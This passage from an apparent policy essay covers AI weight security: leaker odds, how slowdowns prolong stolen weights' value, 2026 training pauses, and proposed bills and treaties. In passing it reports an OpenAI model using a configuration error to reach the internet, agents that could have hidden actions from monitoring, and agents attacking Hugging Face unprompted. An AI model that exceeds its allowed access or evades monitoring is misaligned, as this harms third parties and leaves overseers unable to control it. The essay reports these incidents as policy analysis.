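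A monthly limit suits secrets that soon go out of date, but it misses some important thefts. It doesn't cover a spy who waits six weeks before passing on a method that will stay valuable for three years. A company could also stay under the limit and still lose the most important idea of the month, because that idea might fit in a single sentence.

To stay under the limit, a company mostly has to reduce the number of people who know its secrets. Dean starts from an assumption that about 0.5% of the employees with access are leaking to the other side, roughly the rate of spying he gives for the most important people on the Manhattan Project. If each employee independently has that chance of being a leaker, the odds change like this:

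| Employees with access | Chance of at least one leaker |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 30 | 14% |

In Dean's forecast, the leading American company gets down to about 100 people by the end of 2027, helped by AI systems that do much of the research. It reaches level 5 for secrets only in 2028. Aschenbrenner was more hopeful. He thought only dozens of people needed the details of any one breakthrough, and pointed to trading firms that keep strategies secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour.

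The company also has to decide which methods are worth hiding from its own engineers. If rivals will probably discover a method within a few weeks, hiding it may hurt the company more than a theft would. The case for restricting access is much stronger for a method that could stay secret for three years.

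## What changes if AI development slows, and what states can agree on

Stolen weights stay exclusive only until other developers catch up, so anything that slows those developers makes the theft more valuable. This became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training their most capable models and their leaders called for limits on the pace of AI progress.

### Half speed and a full halt

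Let G be the gap in ability between a frontier model and the best open-weight one, and f the speed at which open-weight developers improve. Then

useful life = G / f

Open-weight developers need eight months to match a model with a four-month lead if they work at half their usual speed. If they stop work, or stop publishing, f is zero and the model's useful life has no end date.

| Open-weight progress | Useful life | Value left if the thief starts two months late | Chance that nobody steals the file in its useful life |
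|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 4 months | 25% | 90% |
| Half speed | 8 months | 56% | 81% |
| None | No end date | 100% | 5% after ten years, and still falling |

The third column assumes that value falls in a straight line, and the fourth assumes a 5% chance of theft every two months.

In the last row, weights are much more like plutonium. A broker could hide them for years while looking for a buyer, and the owner would have to guard them indefinitely.

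A halt would also change how a country gets a better model. Today, a country that is behind can train its own or wait for a free one. Under an agreed halt, training would break the agreement and nobody would release a free equivalent. Secret training would take a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity, which other governments might notice, whereas a stolen model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fit on one eight-chip machine. Theft would probably become the cheapest way to get ahead and the hardest to detect.

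Stolen weights wouldn't hold their value as well as plutonium even during a halt, because defences would keep improving. Training an equally capable model might also keep getting cheaper. If better methods cut the cost threefold a year, a model that cost $100 million to train at the start of the halt would cost about $400,000 to match after five years. Far more people could then afford to break the halt, and the stolen file would matter less. To last, a halt would have to slow research into training methods as well as large training runs.

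### The followers' speed matters more than the leader's

The speed in the formula is that of the developers who are catching up. If only the leading companies slow down, open-weight developers still match today's best model on about the same date. They might take slightly longer if they rely on the leaders' outputs for training, but the main effect of the slowdown is to shrink the leaders' next lead.

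Slowing the followers has the opposite effect. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, and puts America's AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If that is right, the United States could slow AI development in both countries by restraining its own companies and tightening the supply of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress to add stricter chip export controls to the year-end defence bill.

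People usually defend chip controls as a way to keep the American lead. But a longer lead also keeps stolen American weights useful for longer, which suggests that tighter chip controls need to come with better weight security.

Restrictions on open-weight models would have a similar effect. After Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, the Trump administration was reportedly debating how to respond. According to Transformer, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that the administration would end up making it legally risky to use Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic has argued that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, wherever they come from.

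The argument continued in October. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thought it unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution, but wanted any licensing system to include free-speech protections. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) called instead for a legal safe harbour for open weights.

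Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A ban on publishing would therefore keep stolen weights useful for longer only if they came from a closed model that was better than the best open model when the ban began.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's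 *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

Even if every developer had stopped for those 11 days, weights with a useful life of four months would have stayed useful for less than four and a half months. Only OpenAI stopped, so the pause probably made almost no difference to how long existing weights stayed valuable.

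OpenAI was mainly trying to stop its own models from getting out, but some of its measures also hinder thieves. For example, it barred internet access before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026). That would also make it harder for a spy to copy weights slowly over the network. In a pilot review earlier that year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

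Anthropic's delay was longer. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this was primarily to improve the security of the model's weights and how reliably the model behaves. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because its competitors keep going, Anthropic loses ground during the delay, and the weights it already has stay useful for hardly any longer.

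A delay before training creates no new file to steal, but holding back a finished model makes its weights more worth stealing. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models. These decisions may well have been right, but if the companies keep the weights, each delay means protecting them for longer.

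### Amodei's speed limit

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the industry must slow down enough for safety work to keep up, because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

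In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. So of the two cases in the formula, his plan is closer to half speed.

The sequel proposes that after training a much more capable model, a company should have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. Regulators could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It also reports that Anthropic will still use new models for safety and security research during that time if it has checked that they are safe to use internally.

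A thief wouldn't have to observe a 90-day wait that held the owner back. Suppose a stolen model makes AI research five times as fast and the thief has it working after one month. In the remaining two months, the thief would gain eight months of research if they had enough chips, or about one month if they were as short of chips as DeepSeek. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and it is a good reason to have the strongest security in place before the wait begins.

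Some critics think the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would support a strong bill, because of its lobbying so far.

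### Who would guard the finished weights

Most of the 2026 proposals cover training or releasing new models, so a company could comply with them and still leave a finished model badly guarded.

Mynavi News summarises one principle in Amodei's sequel as letting the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability without meeting the corresponding safety and security standards. That would give companies a strong reason to guard their newest weights. But a shelved model is neither in training nor deployed, so on this description the threat of a block might not apply to it.

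Anthropic has started to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. This protects some existing weights, but the requirement is only company policy.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which it shared with members of Congress, seems to do less. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists duties to test models, publish safety plans, report incidents and accept outside reviews, but no duty to guard weights. The government could ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

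OpenAI proposed on 30 November that the industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But a developer can't monitor a stolen copy, so a limit based on monitoring works only if the weights remain secure.

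The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to covering existing weight files. It would ban developing, acquiring or distributing superintelligent systems, and a new federal department could order dangerous AI systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Making a model inoperative is a bit like diluting highly enriched uranium, but it doesn't affect copies that have already been taken. The bill was introduced in September and remains in committee. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau and colleagues report that it is still unclear what the party will do about AI.

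None of these proposals, as described, would clearly require a company to keep guarding a dangerous model it had finished and no longer used. This matters less while free models catch up within months, but under a halt, the weights of those unused models would be the most valuable things in the industry.

### Treaties take longer than models last

Governments can take years to negotiate over fissile material because it stays usable. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with material in international transport. In July 2005 its members adopted an amendment extending it to civilian material and facilities inside each country, but two thirds of them had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect, which took until May 2016. Any plutonium that worried the negotiators in 2005 was just as usable 11 years later. At the recent rate, the lead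 in AI would change about 80 times in that period.

Fissile material can also outlast the governments that make it. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its plutonium and highly enriched uranium remained, and the United States spent years helping Russia guard them. In 2000 the two countries agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium each. Russia suspended that agreement in 2016 and withdrew in 2025, and most of the plutonium still exists.

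A treaty that named a specific AI model would be out of date before it took effect. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material classifies material by type and amount rather than naming particular pieces, and its strictest category starts at two kilograms of plutonium. That threshold can stay the same for decades because physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs.

An AI treaty could limit training computation, but the limit would soon be too high. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ calculations when governments sign would take about a ninth of that two years later. Governments would need a way to lower the limit without ratifying the treaty again.

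States could instead agree on capability levels, such as a model's scores on tests of hacking and biology. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. But capability is hard to measure, and Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier.

Rules about practices and sites would go out of date more slowly. Governments could agree that any model above a certain level must stay in a restricted data centre with few staff, and the rule would cover each new model as it arrived. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. But foreign inspectors would be a security risk. An inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to design a better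 bomb, but one inside an AI company might overhear a method worth stealing.

So far, governments have agreed on much less than this. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House towards an incident hotline with China. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. By September, China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

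### Does a short life help states to cooperate?

Nobody has tested whether states can agree more easily when stolen model weights lose their value quickly, and the arguments on both sides are inferences. Agreement may be easier because each leak does limited damage. A government that loses a model with a four-month lead loses four months of exclusive use, so it can take more risks with a partner it doesn't fully trust.

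Suppose that cooperation is worth b a year to a state and would last another n years, and that it ends if the state steals a model worth g. Stealing then pays only if

g > b × n

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state caught stealing a model would lose cooperation worth 10 a year for five years, or 50 in total. If the model is worth 10 a month at first and its value falls in a straight line to zero over four months, the theft gains the state 20. If the decline takes eight months, the gain is 40, still less than the loss. At 12 months it is 60, and stealing becomes worthwhile. An agreement that slows progress keeps stolen models valuable for longer, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting, especially for a state that thinks nobody will notice.

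The pessimistic argument is that states cooperated on nuclear security because the danger wouldn't go away by itself. The United States paid to protect Russian material because a theft could have led to a bomb decades later. A government worried about a particular set of weights can wait, and may expect the problem to disappear before diplomats have drafted an agreement.

The United States and China would also have less in common than the United States and Russia did. The most valuable closed models are mostly American, while Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. China would therefore mainly be promising not to steal weights, and would get less protection for its own models in return.

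This argument is right about single models but too pessimistic about the industry, because leading companies will keep producing models that need guarding. Both governments would also be in danger if terrorists got a model that was very good at biology, whichever country it came from. A halt in training would prolong that shared interest, because the same weights would stay dangerous for years, but they would also stay worth stealing. Governments that agreed to a halt would need rules from the first day for guarding the finished weights.
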